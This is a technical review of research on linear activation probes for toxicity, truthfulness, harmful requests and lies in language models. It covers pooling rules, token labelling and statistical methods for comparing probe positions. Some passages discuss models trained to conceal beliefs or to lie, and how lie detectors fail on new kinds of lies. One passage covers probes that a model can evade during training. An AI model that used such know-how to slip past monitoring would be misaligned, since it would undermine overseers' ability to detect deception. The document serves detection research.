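In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced what toxicity and truth probes respond to inside Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They trained the toxicity probe on ParaDetox, which pairs toxic sentences with inoffensive rewrites, and the truth probe on three of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, which cover cities, Spanish vocabulary and counterfactual claims. For each probe, they split 10,000 texts of at most 60 tokens into training and test sets and took the difference between the average activations of the two classes at the last token.

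To explain a probe's score, the researchers replaced the model's feed-forward networks with a transcoder, which approximates each network's output as a sum of a few active features. Many features respond to a recognisable kind of text, such as place names. For 100 prompts per concept, the researchers traced which features contributed to the probe's score. They then used only the presence or absence of these features to predict how far each prompt was from the probe's decision boundary. Spearman's correlation measures how well the predicted ranking matches the real one, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship. The table gives the results for Gemma, whose layers are numbered from 0 to 25.

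| | Toxicity | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Highest correlation | 0.86, at layer 10 | 0.66, at layer 12 |
| Where features predict the score | Every layer (above 0.66) | Mainly layers 7 to 15 |
| Most informative features | Two at layer 0, each in about half the prompts | Mostly middle-layer features, several in only 14 to 21 of 100 prompts |
| Layer where the probe's score rises fastest | 22 | 14 |
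| Probe accuracy at that layer | 90.0% | 88.2% |

One of the two layer-0 features responds to derogatory words about intelligence, and the other to expletives and slurs. When either is present, the predicted score changes by more than 17 points. Attention has run only once by then, so these features probably depend mostly on the word itself. The truth features respond to things like place names and the style of news reports, which are weaker clues because they appear in both true and false statements.

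The toxicity signal seems to appear as soon as the model processes offensive words and to keep strengthening until near the final layer. The toxicity probe's score rises fastest at layer 22, well after the truth probe's, so the results don't simply show toxicity appearing early and truth late. Llama's results don't help settle the matter, because its truth probe was only 55% accurate at the layer that Palit and colleagues chose.

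The datasets may also account for much of the contrast. The inoffensive rewrites remove the offensive words, so a list of swear words could classify many of the pairs. Palit and colleagues argue that pairing sentences on the same topic stops the probe from relying on keywords, but the offensive words still distinguish the two classes. Keyword lists would do badly on the city statements, even a list of country names, because the same countries appear in both true and false statements.

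The feature labels also call for some caution. The "expletive" feature appeared in 87 of 100 film reviews, with nearly the same strength in positive and negative ones, so it must respond to something broader than expletives.

The study provides limited evidence about position because every probe read the last token, and the regression recorded which features were present but not where they occurred. The study didn't test how well a probe would work at the insult itself. It shows that enough information about toxic wording reaches the end of a short sentence for a last-token probe to be 90% accurate.

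Palit and colleagues also tested, with 50 prompts per concept, whether the last token holds only information used to predict the next word. They removed the features that contributed to the probe's score but not to the predicted next word. The average toxicity score fell from 102.5 to 41.3, and the most likely next word never changed. For truthfulness, the score fell only from 41.9 to 29.8, and the next word changed in 25% of cases. Much of the toxicity signal at the last token thus seems separate from next-word prediction, at least for these prompts.

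### Averages, maxima and mixed rules

Most toxicity probes average over tokens. In an early example, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) averaged GPT-2 Medium's last-layer activations over every token in each of 561,808 online comments from the Jigsaw dataset. They trained a linear probe on 90% of the comments, and it classified the rest with 94% accuracy.

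The probe was built to find toxic directions in the model's weights, and its average over token positions was not compared with other positions. Nearly all the words that the probe's direction makes most likely are obscenities, which fits the idea that explicit toxicity is tied to vocabulary. However, the last layer is used to predict the next word, so the result may partly reflect the model predicting more swearing after swearing.

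Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, averaged activations over only the tokens that the model generated. They gave Gemma-3-1B toxic comments, had it write replies of up to 64 tokens, and labelled the replies with a separate toxicity classifier. They trained each probe on layer 20 activations from 500 replies. Leaving out the prompt makes sense because every prompt was toxic and the label concerned only the reply. The reply's activations can still carry information about the prompt, since the model attends to it.

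The probes still worked well after further training had changed the model. After ordinary fine-tuning on toxic comments, their AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.97. After training that used the text classifier to prefer less toxic replies, existing probes scored 0.87 and newly trained ones 0.77. When a single probe was used to choose the preferred replies instead, the scores were 0.94 and 0.93, respectively. These results come from one training run. After this preference training, 11% to 15% of replies to 100 test prompts were toxic. If the AUROCs come from the same prompts, each depends on only 11 to 15 toxic replies.

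Wehner and Fritz chose averaging to capture toxicity throughout the reply and did not compare it with another reading rule. But they cite work by Gupta and Jenner in which attention-based and maximum-based probes were harder for a model to evade during training than standard linear ones. This may be partly because averaging dilutes a high score on a single token. In a 64-token reply, an extra 6.4 points on a one-token insult raises the average score by only 0.1. The model can cancel this by lowering the scores of the other 63 tokens by about 0.1 each, without removing the insult, but the maximum score would stay high.

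*Whispering Experts* (Suau et al., 2024) uses each neuron's maximum activation across tokens to find neurons related to toxicity. This method is better at finding neurons that respond strongly to one insult than neurons that respond weakly throughout an abusive comment.

A third approach averages activations during training but scores individual tokens during generation. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) wanted to steer a model away from toxicity only where necessary. For each layer, they trained a linear probe on the average activations of 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. As the model generates text, the probe's score for each token sets how strongly the method steers there.

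They chose averages because they had no token labels and the start of a toxic sentence can be harmless. They call averaging "not optimal" but more stable than training on individual tokens. Despite the mismatch between training and use, adding the mixed rule to a standard steering method reduced the toxicity of Qwen-2.5-7B's output from 14.2% to 9.8% among settings that largely preserved the model's other abilities. Without steering, toxicity was 29.4%.

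The mismatch may have caused less trouble than it did for last-token truth probes because a sentence average at least constrains the scores of ordinary words. False alarms also matter less in steering than in detection, because each one only slightly changes one activation. Scoring each token was not always better, however. On the same model, CAST, an earlier method that makes a yes-or-no decision about whether to steer, reached 11.1%, lower than two of the three basic steering methods did with token-by-token scaling.

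### Learned weights on ToxicChat

*A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026) compares several ways of combining tokens on toxicity data. The ToxicChat dataset it uses contains 10,166 prompts that people sent to chatbots, and its toxicity labels also cover attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The probes first combine all the tokens within each layer, then combine the layers.

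The simplest version takes the mean or maximum of each coordinate. The second, a scoring gate, learns a weight for each token and each layer. The third uses a small attention network to mix information between tokens before pooling them. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged prompts that are toxic with the share of toxic prompts that the probe flags.

| Model | Direct pooling | Scoring gate | Attention network |
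|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.5 | 80.5 | 84.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 77.4 | 79.2 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 73.2 | 80.9 | 83.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, trained on a different safety dataset | 53.3 | 64.8 | 72.9 |

The order is the same in every row, and the gaps are large when the training data comes from elsewhere. But the probes differ greatly in size. On Llama, direct pooling has about 3,000 trainable parameters, the gate has 100,000 and the attention network has 35 million. Meyoyan and Del Corro argue that the gains come mainly from where the probe reads. Attention networks with 18 million to 283 million parameters all scored between 82.8 and 84.5, which supports their argument. Size therefore matters little within that range, but even the smallest of these networks is 180 times the size of the gate.

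The gate also can't single out one offensive word. It limits each token's score to between −1 and 1 before turning the scores into weights, so the highest possible weight is e² ≈ 7.4 times the lowest. In a prompt of 200 tokens, one token can get at most

7.4 / (7.4 + 199) ≈ 3.6%

of the total. Its lead over direct pooling must therefore come from mild preferences among many tokens, from its weighting of layers, or from both. On correctly classified toxic prompts, it spread its weight over layers 17 to 28. There is no matching analysis of which tokens it preferred.

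None of the probes uses only the last token. The closest to a last-token probe is MULI, an earlier method that classifies prompts from the model's scores for the first word of its reply, and so uses the end of the prompt. With the same Llama model, MULI had an F1 of 83.8 on WildGuardMix, a large collection of harmful and harmless requests, compared with 82.8 for direct pooling. In detecting the sentiment of long film reviews, direct pooling had an accuracy of 94.1%, compared with 86.5% for MULI.

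One likely reason is that the model has to either refuse or comply after a harmful request, so the start of its reply reveals a lot about the request. A film review requires no similar choice. The end of the prompt may therefore work for detecting harmful requests to a chatbot but not toxic comments in general.

These results also help interpret the GPT-2 probe's 94% accuracy. The attention network on Llama was 96.1% accurate on ToxicChat, but its F1 was only 84.5. When most texts are harmless, a detector can miss many toxic ones and still have high accuracy.

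### Finding toxic tokens by deletion

Training a probe on individual tokens requires token labels, and toxicity has no reference answer to search for. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, get the labels by deleting one token at a time. They took 2,000 prompts that tend to lead to toxic text and had a model continue each one for up to 20 tokens. A toxicity classifier then scored the complete continuation, and scored it again with each token removed or masked. If s(y) is the score of the continuation y, and y without token t is y^(−t), token t is toxic when

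s(y) − s(y^(−t)) ≥ 0.5

Suppose the continuation is "Your essay is stupid and late." The scores below are invented for illustration.

| Token removed | Remaining text | Score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Your essay is stupid and late. | 0.92 | |
| "Your" | essay is stupid and late. | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| "essay" | Your is stupid and late. | 0.93 | −0.01 |
| "stupid" | Your essay is and late. | 0.08 | 0.84 |
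| "late" | Your essay is stupid and. | 0.94 | −0.02 |

Only "stupid" passes the threshold, which is the right result. A 20-token continuation needs 21 classifier runs.

The method breaks down when there are two insults, as in "Your essay is stupid and idiotic." Without "stupid", the sentence is still toxic because of "idiotic", and the reverse is also true. Suppose the classifier would give the sentence a score of q₁ with only the first insult and q₂ with only the second, and combines them as

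s = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)

Removing the first insult then lowers the score by q₁(1 − q₂). If both are 0.9, the full score is 0.99 and each drop is 0.09, so neither word gets a toxic label. Two equally strong insults can never get a toxic label under this formula, because q(1 − q) is at most 0.25. Singh and colleagues also tried thresholds from 0.3 to 0.8, which are all above that maximum. Real classifiers combine words in more complicated ways, but they have the same basic problem, and it affects the most abusive texts most.

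Harm can also be spread over a phrase. In "Do us all a favour and never speak again", deleting any one word may leave the hostility intact, in which case the method labels no token as toxic. In "Nobody here would miss you", deleting "Nobody" turns the insult into something close to a compliment, so the method might label "Nobody" as toxic. The insult does depend on that word, but a probe trained on such labels could learn to associate an ordinary pronoun with toxicity.

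Deleting pairs of words would catch the double insult, but a 20-token text has 190 pairs, so this needs about ten times as many classifier runs as deleting single words. It would still miss a phrase that stays hostile without any two of its words. Deleting more words doesn't help if the classifier misses the toxicity in the full text, because a score below 0.5 cannot drop by 0.5.

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that toxicity often depends on context and on how words combine, so they score complete continuations. They have no human labels for individual tokens to check their results, so their evidence is indirect. They use their own labels to find directions in the model's final layer, then remove those directions during generation.

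For this, they save the activation one position before each toxic token, from which the model writes that token. In the essay example, that position is the word "is". It suits steering, but as in the Berlin sentence, it can't reveal which word follows.

Removing the directions at every step lowered the average toxicity of Mistral-7B's output from 50.4% to 31.4%. In another version, a probe predicted at each step whether the next token would be toxic, and the method intervened, somewhat more strongly, only when the probe predicted toxicity. This lowered toxicity to 28.6% and made the text more fluent than intervening at every step. The activations just before a toxic word therefore seem to help predict it, although the result doesn't show how accurate the probe is.

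The method had almost no effect on GPT-2 Medium. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the small model's limited capacity, but the number of directions they use may be a simpler explanation. They remove part of the activation along 1,024 directions, and GPT-2 Medium's activations have only 1,024 dimensions. If those directions span the whole space, the method only shrinks the vector by 10%, which doesn't change the ranking of possible next words. In that case, the failure isn't evidence against the token labels.

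### Offensive words in harmless text

A text can contain an offensive word without being abusive, as when someone quotes an insult to report harassment, says "You are not stupid," or uses a slur for their own group in a friendly way. Models process text from left to right, so the best token position for detecting toxicity depends on where the clarifying context appears.

The activation at an offensive word can reflect context that comes before it. Palit and colleagues give the example of a harassment report that introduces a toxic quotation and then continues with "The platform", after which the model may safely predict "removed". The text before the quotation is enough to identify it as a quotation. A probe could use this context, but only if its training data includes quotations labelled as harmless. Otherwise it may correctly detect toxic content in the quotation but wrongly flag the report.

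Negation also usually comes before the word it negates, so the activation at "stupid" in "You are not stupid" can depend on "not". Whether a probe detects the negation probably depends on the layer. The layer-0 features in the toxicity probe seem to respond mainly to individual words. A list of active features predicted the probe's score much less well for sentiment than for toxicity, which Palit and colleagues attribute partly to negation and metaphor.

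A detector that reads only the offensive word misses any context that comes after it. The texts "You're an idiot" and "You're an idiot, he told me, and later he apologised" have identical activations over the words they share. A detector that uses the highest token score and flags the first text must therefore also flag the second, however well it is trained. A detector that uses the last token or the average can respond to the later words.

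A similar problem occurs with "You are a pig" and "You are a pig farmer". The activation at "pig" is the same in both, so a detector that reacts there will either miss the insult or wrongly flag the harmless sentence. Waiting for the next token solves this, because it will be "farmer" in one and perhaps a full stop in the other. A deletion-based label on "pig" has the same weakness as a label on "three" in the octopus example.

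There may be no good token position for detecting whether a reclaimed slur is toxic. Whether the word is friendly can depend on who is speaking and to whom, and the activations can't reveal this if the text doesn't indicate it.

### Abuse without offensive words

In implicit abuse, every word is harmless by itself. ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written statements about minority groups that Hartvigsen and colleagues released in 2022, focuses on such cases. The invented sentence "Count your change twice if the cashier is from Eastford" implies that people from Eastford are dishonest. "Count your change twice if the cashier is in a hurry" begins with the same eight words but insults nobody.

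As with the false statement about Berlin, a probe can detect the difference only at the word that completes the claim and the full stop after it. Probing for implicit toxicity therefore seems more like probing for falsehood than probing for open insults.

Labelling this sentence by deletion would be risky. If the classifier detects the prejudice, removing "Eastford" might lower the toxicity score enough that the method labels the town's name as toxic. A probe trained on many such labels could flag every mention of the group, including complaints about prejudice against it. Labelling the whole statement and adding harmless sentences about the same group to the training data would reduce this risk.

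Reading only the last token also has the same drawback for toxicity as for false claims, since several friendly sentences may follow the abuse, like the comments after "Sydney". Reading the end of each sentence is a natural compromise. The sentiment experiments with commas and full stops support this indirectly, but those texts mostly expressed feelings openly.

### Which position suits which kind of toxicity

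The studies measured several of these reading rules on toxicity, but none compared the insult, the last token and a pooled score on the same texts, so the table's recommendations are mostly inferences.

| Kind of text | Suggested reading rule | What studies measured | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, openly abusive text | Mean or last token | AUROC of about 0.96 for the mean on model replies, and 90% accuracy for the last token on ParaDetox | That the two would do about equally well on the same texts |
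| One insult in a long comment | Maximum, or the highest average over a short window | The mean missed 99% of cyberattack requests hidden in very long inputs | That an isolated insult behaves like a hidden request |
| Insult that later words put in context | End of the sentence | No direct test | That the end reflects the context (that the maximum can't is certain) |
| Implicit abuse | End of each sentence, or an attention probe | No direct test | That it resembles falsehood in needing a completed statement |
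| Harmful request to a chatbot | Attention over all tokens, or the end of the prompt | F1 of 84 to 86 for attention on ToxicChat, and 83.8 for the end of the prompt on WildGuardMix | How much of the attention network's lead comes from choosing tokens |

Someone who doesn't know which kind of toxicity to expect could score the end of every sentence and use the highest score. The activations then need to retain information about an insult only until the end of its sentence, and a quotation can still be recognised if the sentence identifies it as one. However, a correction in the next sentence would not lower the earlier sentence's score. The rule would also do badly on social media posts with little punctuation, where a fixed window of tokens may work better.

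## Testing whether one position beats another

A fair comparison between a probe at the exact answer and one at the last token changes only the position. Many published comparisons also change something else.

### Labels and splits

The developer first has to decide whether the label covers the whole response or only the short answer. If it covers the whole response, a probe at the exact answer loses points for missing errors later in the text, which it can't detect. If it covers only the short answer, the last-token probe may lose points for detecting a real error in the comment that follows. The developer can spot this problem by reading the responses on which the two probes disagree, because many will contain a correct answer with a false comment.

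The labelling method can also change the result. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) scored the same detectors against labels from ROUGE, which measures how much of an answer's wording matches a reference answer, and labels from GPT-4o mini, which judged the meaning. With Mistral-7B on real search queries, a detector based on the probability of the text had an AUROC of 0.852 against the ROUGE labels and 0.584 against the GPT-4o mini labels. ROUGE marked nearly all answers longer than 100 tokens as wrong, whatever their content, so a detector could match the ROUGE labels by responding to length. If the ranking of two positions changes with the labelling method, checking a sample of answers by hand can help decide which labels to trust.

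Probes at different token positions need to be tested on the same responses. Orgad and colleagues' extraction procedure drops responses in which it finds no valid answer, and these may be unusually hard to classify. Testing the last-token probe on all responses but the exact-answer probe only on those that remain could favour the exact-answer probe.

The next step is to split the data by question. If answers to the same question appear in both the training and test sets, a probe can score well by memorising how often the model got that question wrong. This raises scores most at the end of the prompt, where all answers to a question share one activation, so a random split favours that position. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) instead holds out whole base problems with all their variants. It also trains on four types of error and tests on a fifth. A sharp drop in accuracy under either split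 suggests that the probe learned particular problems or the surface features of particular errors.

### Layers, tuning and the final test

The developer should choose a layer separately for each position, using validation data not used to train the probes or compute the final scores. Comparing positions at one shared layer favours whichever position works best at that layer. If the ranking flips between neighbouring layers, a result from one layer is weak evidence that one position is better.

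Choosing the layer on the test data makes a method look better through luck alone. Suppose 32 layers are equally good and each measured AUROC has an independent random error of about 0.019. On average, the highest-scoring layer will then appear about 0.04 better than it is. Real layers share test examples, so their errors are correlated and the inflation is smaller. But a method that picks from 32 layers still has an unfair advantage over one with a fixed layer, which disappears on fresh data.

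The same applies to every other setting. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) searches combinations of layers, four pooling rules and three penalties on large weights. It picks the combination with the best cross-validation score, keeping related examples in the same fold, and tests it on 152 held-out code samples. For each of the five models, the search chose either the maximum or a sliding-window version of it. A developer comparing positions could run the same search but keep the best settings for each pooling rule, not only the best overall. Each probe should also be trained on the positions it will read, since a mismatch can make a good position look bad.

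In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tuned several lie detectors on 3,000 examples whose questions and system prompts did not appear in the main test. Researchers often discover that methods were tuned unequally when they give the weaker one the same tuning search and most of the performance gap closes.

After these choices, the developer should run the final test once. Changing the method in response to a test score turns the test set into validation data. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective* describes this problem in a July 2026 lie-detection contest, where teams could submit a new version every 30 minutes. Two EleutherAI members tried about 290 detector modules in a month. Near the top of the public ranking, detectors that differed by a few thousandths of AUROC could behave very differently on a new kind of deception.

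### Length, topic and wording

A probe can perform well without detecting falsehood or toxicity if the labels correlate with something easier to detect. Response length is the simplest case to check, using each response's token count as its score. In *The Illusion of Progress*, length alone reached AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.73 across two models and three question sets, while semantic entropy averaged 0.77 and 0.73 on the same models. One activation-based detector's scores correlated with length at 0.83 and 0.89.

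The link between length and error can be strong, but it depends on the task. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports that, for one model and dataset, 27% of the shortest fifth of responses contained hallucinations, compared with 85% of the longest fifth. In *HalluCXR* (2026), which tests models that interpret chest X-rays, length predicted hallucinations well for open-ended questions but not for narrow ones (AUROC 0.449), whose answers were all short. The length baseline should therefore cover each question type separately.

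Length can also distort a comparison between positions. The activation at the last token may reflect how much text came before it, while the exact answer usually appears before most of the comment. Comparing positions within narrow length ranges reduces any advantage the last token gets from this. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) used length ranges to compare its own detector with a judge model, and the detector had the higher AUROC in every length quartile. Among the longest tenth of responses, the detector scored 0.865 ± 0.080 and the judge 0.803 ± 0.106, a gap the study calls unresolvable with only 31 responses. The longest quartile also runs from 174 to 854 characters, so length still varies widely within it.

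A text-only classifier can test whether topic and wording explain a probe's accuracy. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, compared last-token probes for harmful requests with naive Bayes, a simple classifier given only counts of words and short phrases. The probes were more than 98% accurate on data like their training data. Naive Bayes was 84% to 100% accurate, mostly above 95%.

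They then had GPT-4o make the harmful requests harmless while keeping their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". On one dataset, a Llama-3.1-8B probe that had been 99.5% accurate classified only 20.6% of these altered requests as harmless. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the figure rose to 96.0%. The probes had largely learned the openings and structure of harmful requests in their training data. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process".

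The harmless training examples came from general collections of instructions, not from altered versions of the harmful ones, so nothing in training discouraged these shortcuts. The results therefore don't show that every probe must fail this way. The experiments also used activations from only the last token. A developer comparing positions should run each probe on altered texts of this kind. If one position's lead disappears on those texts, the lead probably came from wording.

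### Control tasks

Even with a good split, a flexible probe may succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this using a language model called ELMo and the task of labelling each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on this only by identifying the word and memorising its label. They define

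selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real task and 71.2% on the control, giving a selectivity of 26.0 points. A neural network with one hidden layer was 97.3% accurate on the real task but 92.8% on the control, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task.

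Selectivity can also reverse a ranking based on accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer.

Token positions could differ in the same way. The name is probably easier to identify at "Sydney" than at a full stop forty tokens later. To check, a developer can assign a random label to each distinct answer and train a probe at each position. For example, every response answering "Sydney" gets 1 and every response answering "Caerleon" gets 0. If the exact-answer probe does much better on these random labels, its lead on the real ones may partly come from memorizing which names were usually wrong. Putting all responses with the same answer in either the training set or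 the test set prevents the probe from using memorized names at test time.

When a probe reads many positions, its control should account for position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a chain of reasoning restore a model's success when copied into another run. Activations from earlier positions do so more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, which tests how easily the probe can detect position. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes had a higher AUROC than the second control, by an average of 0.284 in LLaMA-3.1-8B and 0.263 in Qwen-2.5-7B, so they detected more than position.

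*Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles the labels ten times for each of three training runs. On one task, where position alone allows 50% accuracy, the control probes averaged between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes were nearly perfect. Repeating the control helps because a single set of random labels can be unusually easy or hard to learn.

Low selectivity is harder to interpret. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probing method that had been the most selective in other tests scored 74% on a control task, only 20 points below its score on the real one. The paper questions whether control accuracy comes only from the probe, since the activations may themselves contain what the control task needs, such as a word's identity. Low selectivity therefore doesn't prove that the activation lacks the property, but it is a reason to investigate further.

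### How large a difference counts

A test set is a sample, so two equally good positions will rarely get exactly the same AUROC. For an AUROC of A with n₁ positive and n₀ negative examples, a standard approximation for the standard error is

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

with Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). With 200 positive and 200 negative examples and an AUROC of 0.85, the standard error is about 0.019. The 95% interval runs from roughly 0.81 to 0.89. If two positions score 0.85 and 0.86 on separate test sets of this size, the difference has a standard error of about 0.027, so the 0.01 gap means very little.

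Testing both probes on the same responses helps, because a hard response tends to lower both scores. If the errors in the two AUROCs have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference falls to about 0.012, which is still larger than the gap. A gap of 0.01 would equal two standard errors with about 1,200 examples of each class.

The paired bootstrap estimates this uncertainty without assuming a correlation:

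1. Save both probes' scores for every test response.
2. Draw a new test set of the same size at random from these responses, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Calculate both AUROCs on this new set and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

Suppose the exact-answer probe has AUROCs of 0.87, 0.83 and 0.86 on three draws of test responses, and the last-token probe has 0.85, 0.82 and 0.83 on the same draws. Each probe's score varies by 0.03 or 0.04, but the exact-answer probe leads every time, by 0.02, 0.01 and 0.03. If the 95% range of this lead over all draws excludes zero, the lead is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of test responses. Drawing different responses for each probe would make the lead vary more between draws.

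When the test set contains several answers per question, the developer should bootstrap by resampling whole questions instead of single answers. Otherwise, 200 answers to 40 questions count as 200 independent samples. The bootstrap keeps the trained probes fixed, so it doesn't measure variation from training. Retraining both probes on several random samples of the training data shows how large that variation is.

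Comparing many positions also makes false positives more likely. Ten positions make 45 pairs, and if all ten are equally good, testing every pair at a 5% error rate will produce about two false positives on average. It is safer to choose one main comparison in advance and correct for the number of other comparisons.

### Few positive examples

Harmful or deceptive responses may be rare, as hallucinations were in the training data for LongFact. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on 1 to 150 positive examples. They used Gemma-2-9B to detect spam emails and Llama-3.3-70B to detect dishonest answers given under pressure. They trained each probe either on equal numbers of positive and negative examples or with many extra negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty).

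With one to ten positive examples, the extra negatives raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007. On text messages, which the spam probes were not trained on, the extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 when positives were few, but lowered the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate by 3.1 percentage points. Doubling the positives with spam written by a language model helped about as much as doubling them with real examples, but adding ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse.

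The study combined tokens by taking their mean, maximum, last token or softmax-weighted average, and it trained attention probes. On spam, the attention probes had lower AUROCs when trained with many negatives. When trained on balanced data, they often caught a large share of the spam at a 1% false-alarm rate, so their ranking depends on the training mix and the measure. The reported gains from extra negatives are averaged over the best probes and aren't broken down by aggregation rule.

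Two design choices also limit the study's conclusions about positions. The main results use one fixed layer per model and no validation data, to imitate a case where every positive example is too valuable to hold out. This may favour a rule that suits that layer. The linear probes combine activations before scoring them. Taking the maximum this way can mix coordinates from different tokens, which did badly in Fujikawa and Sato's experiments.

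Extra negatives help much less in the test set. With 20 positives and 20 negatives, an AUROC of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.062. Raising the number of negatives to 1,000 lowers the standard error only to 0.054, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from having just 20 positives. Comparing positions therefore requires more positive test examples, even if a few positives are enough to train a good probe.

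### Checking the highlighted token

A high AUROC on whole responses doesn't show that a detector gives its highest score to the false token. In the answer about Australia's capital, one detector might score "Sydney" highest and another "bridge". If both give the response the same overall score, AUROC doesn't reflect this difference.

Comparing positions requires labels for the span of text that contains each error, such as Obeso and colleagues' labels for invented names and dates. For each wrong response, the developer checks whether the highest-scoring token falls within the labelled span. The token just after the span can reasonably count too, since the information often carries over to it. A random choice among the 46 tokens in the Sydney answer would hit the one-word error about 2% of the time. A simple rule such as "highlight the first name" may do far better, so it is a stricter baseline.

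Computing one AUROC over tokens from all responses can overstate how well a detector locates errors. For example, a detector that gives 0.9 to every token in a wrong response and 0.1 to every token in a correct one can't identify which tokens in a wrong response are false. But if there are equal numbers of wrong and correct responses, each with 46 tokens, and each wrong response has one false token, the detector's AUROC over all tokens is about 0.75. Its AUROC within each wrong response is 0.5, which is chance level.

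### New datasets and new kinds of lies

The last step is to repeat the comparison on a new dataset and on responses of a different length. To test the effect of length, the developer can apply the trained probes and cut-offs, without changing them, to much longer responses, where a position or pooling rule that worked on short answers may fail.

Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, tests lie detectors on several kinds of lies, including prompted lies and lies learned through training. It defines a lie as a statement the model believes is false. According to Cooney and colleagues, both probes that follow Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' design and a detector based on answers to unrelated questions had balanced accuracy near chance in many of the benchmark's settings. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest replies correctly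 classified as honest, so guessing gives 50%.

Cooney and colleagues compared two probes on 13 versions of Qwen that they had trained to conceal something, such as a belief about the user's gender. One probe averages its scores over the reply, following Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. For the other, they ask the model "did you lie in the last message?" and apply the probe to the token where it answers yes or no. The table gives the median results.

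| Reading rule | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the reply | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Yes-or-no token | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Averaging did better than the yes-or-no token on prompted lies. On trained lies, the two tied on AUROC, but the yes-or-no token did better at the cut-offs Cooney and colleagues had set on ordinary replies. The probes were also trained on different data, so position may not explain the difference. Some statements may also be wrongly labelled as lies, because a model trained to make a false statement might come to represent it as true.

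In a contest described by EleutherAI, the ranking of two baseline probes, "mean" and "follow-up", changed with both the model and the dataset. For Qwen, the follow-up probe scored higher than the mean probe on one dataset (0.989 against 0.950) and lower on the other (0.480 against 0.617). For Gemma, the order was reversed on both datasets (0.753 against 0.812, then 0.583 against 0.464). After the contest, EleutherAI tested five linear probes on a wider collection of datasets, and each gave lies significantly lower scores than honest replies on at least one new dataset. Reversing evaluation scores below 0.5, as in Orgad and colleagues' transfer tests, would hide this failure.

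Training the whole model as a detector doesn't necessarily make it reliable on new types of lies. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma models to recognise their own lies. This raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lies in the training data, but it reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other types. A review by GPT-5 changed about a quarter of the original labels, so poor labels may explain part of the gap. The labels in a test on new lies need to be checked as carefully as those in the first test.

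### What the model uses

Even if a position beats the others in these tests, probing alone doesn't show that the model uses the property there. Later layers and tokens use only part of the information in an activation, and a probe can detect the rest. For example, a probe at "Sydney" could perhaps detect that the name has six letters, although the rest of the answer doesn't depend on this.

Testing whether the model uses the information at a position requires changing the activation there, as Marks and Tegmark did by patching. Researchers should compare the effect on the output with the effects of a random change of the same size and of the same change at other positions.

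If removing a direction doesn't change the output, the model may still use the property, because it may have copied the information to another token or stored it in several directions. *Refit the Probe* makes the second point in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test". After removing a direction, researchers can train a new probe on what remains of the activations. If the new probe can still predict the label, the removal was incomplete.

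Even if the output does change, the model may not normally store the property at that position, as Marks and Tegmark's results for LLaMA-2-70B suggest. This doesn't prevent detection, because a probe can read information even if the model doesn't use it.
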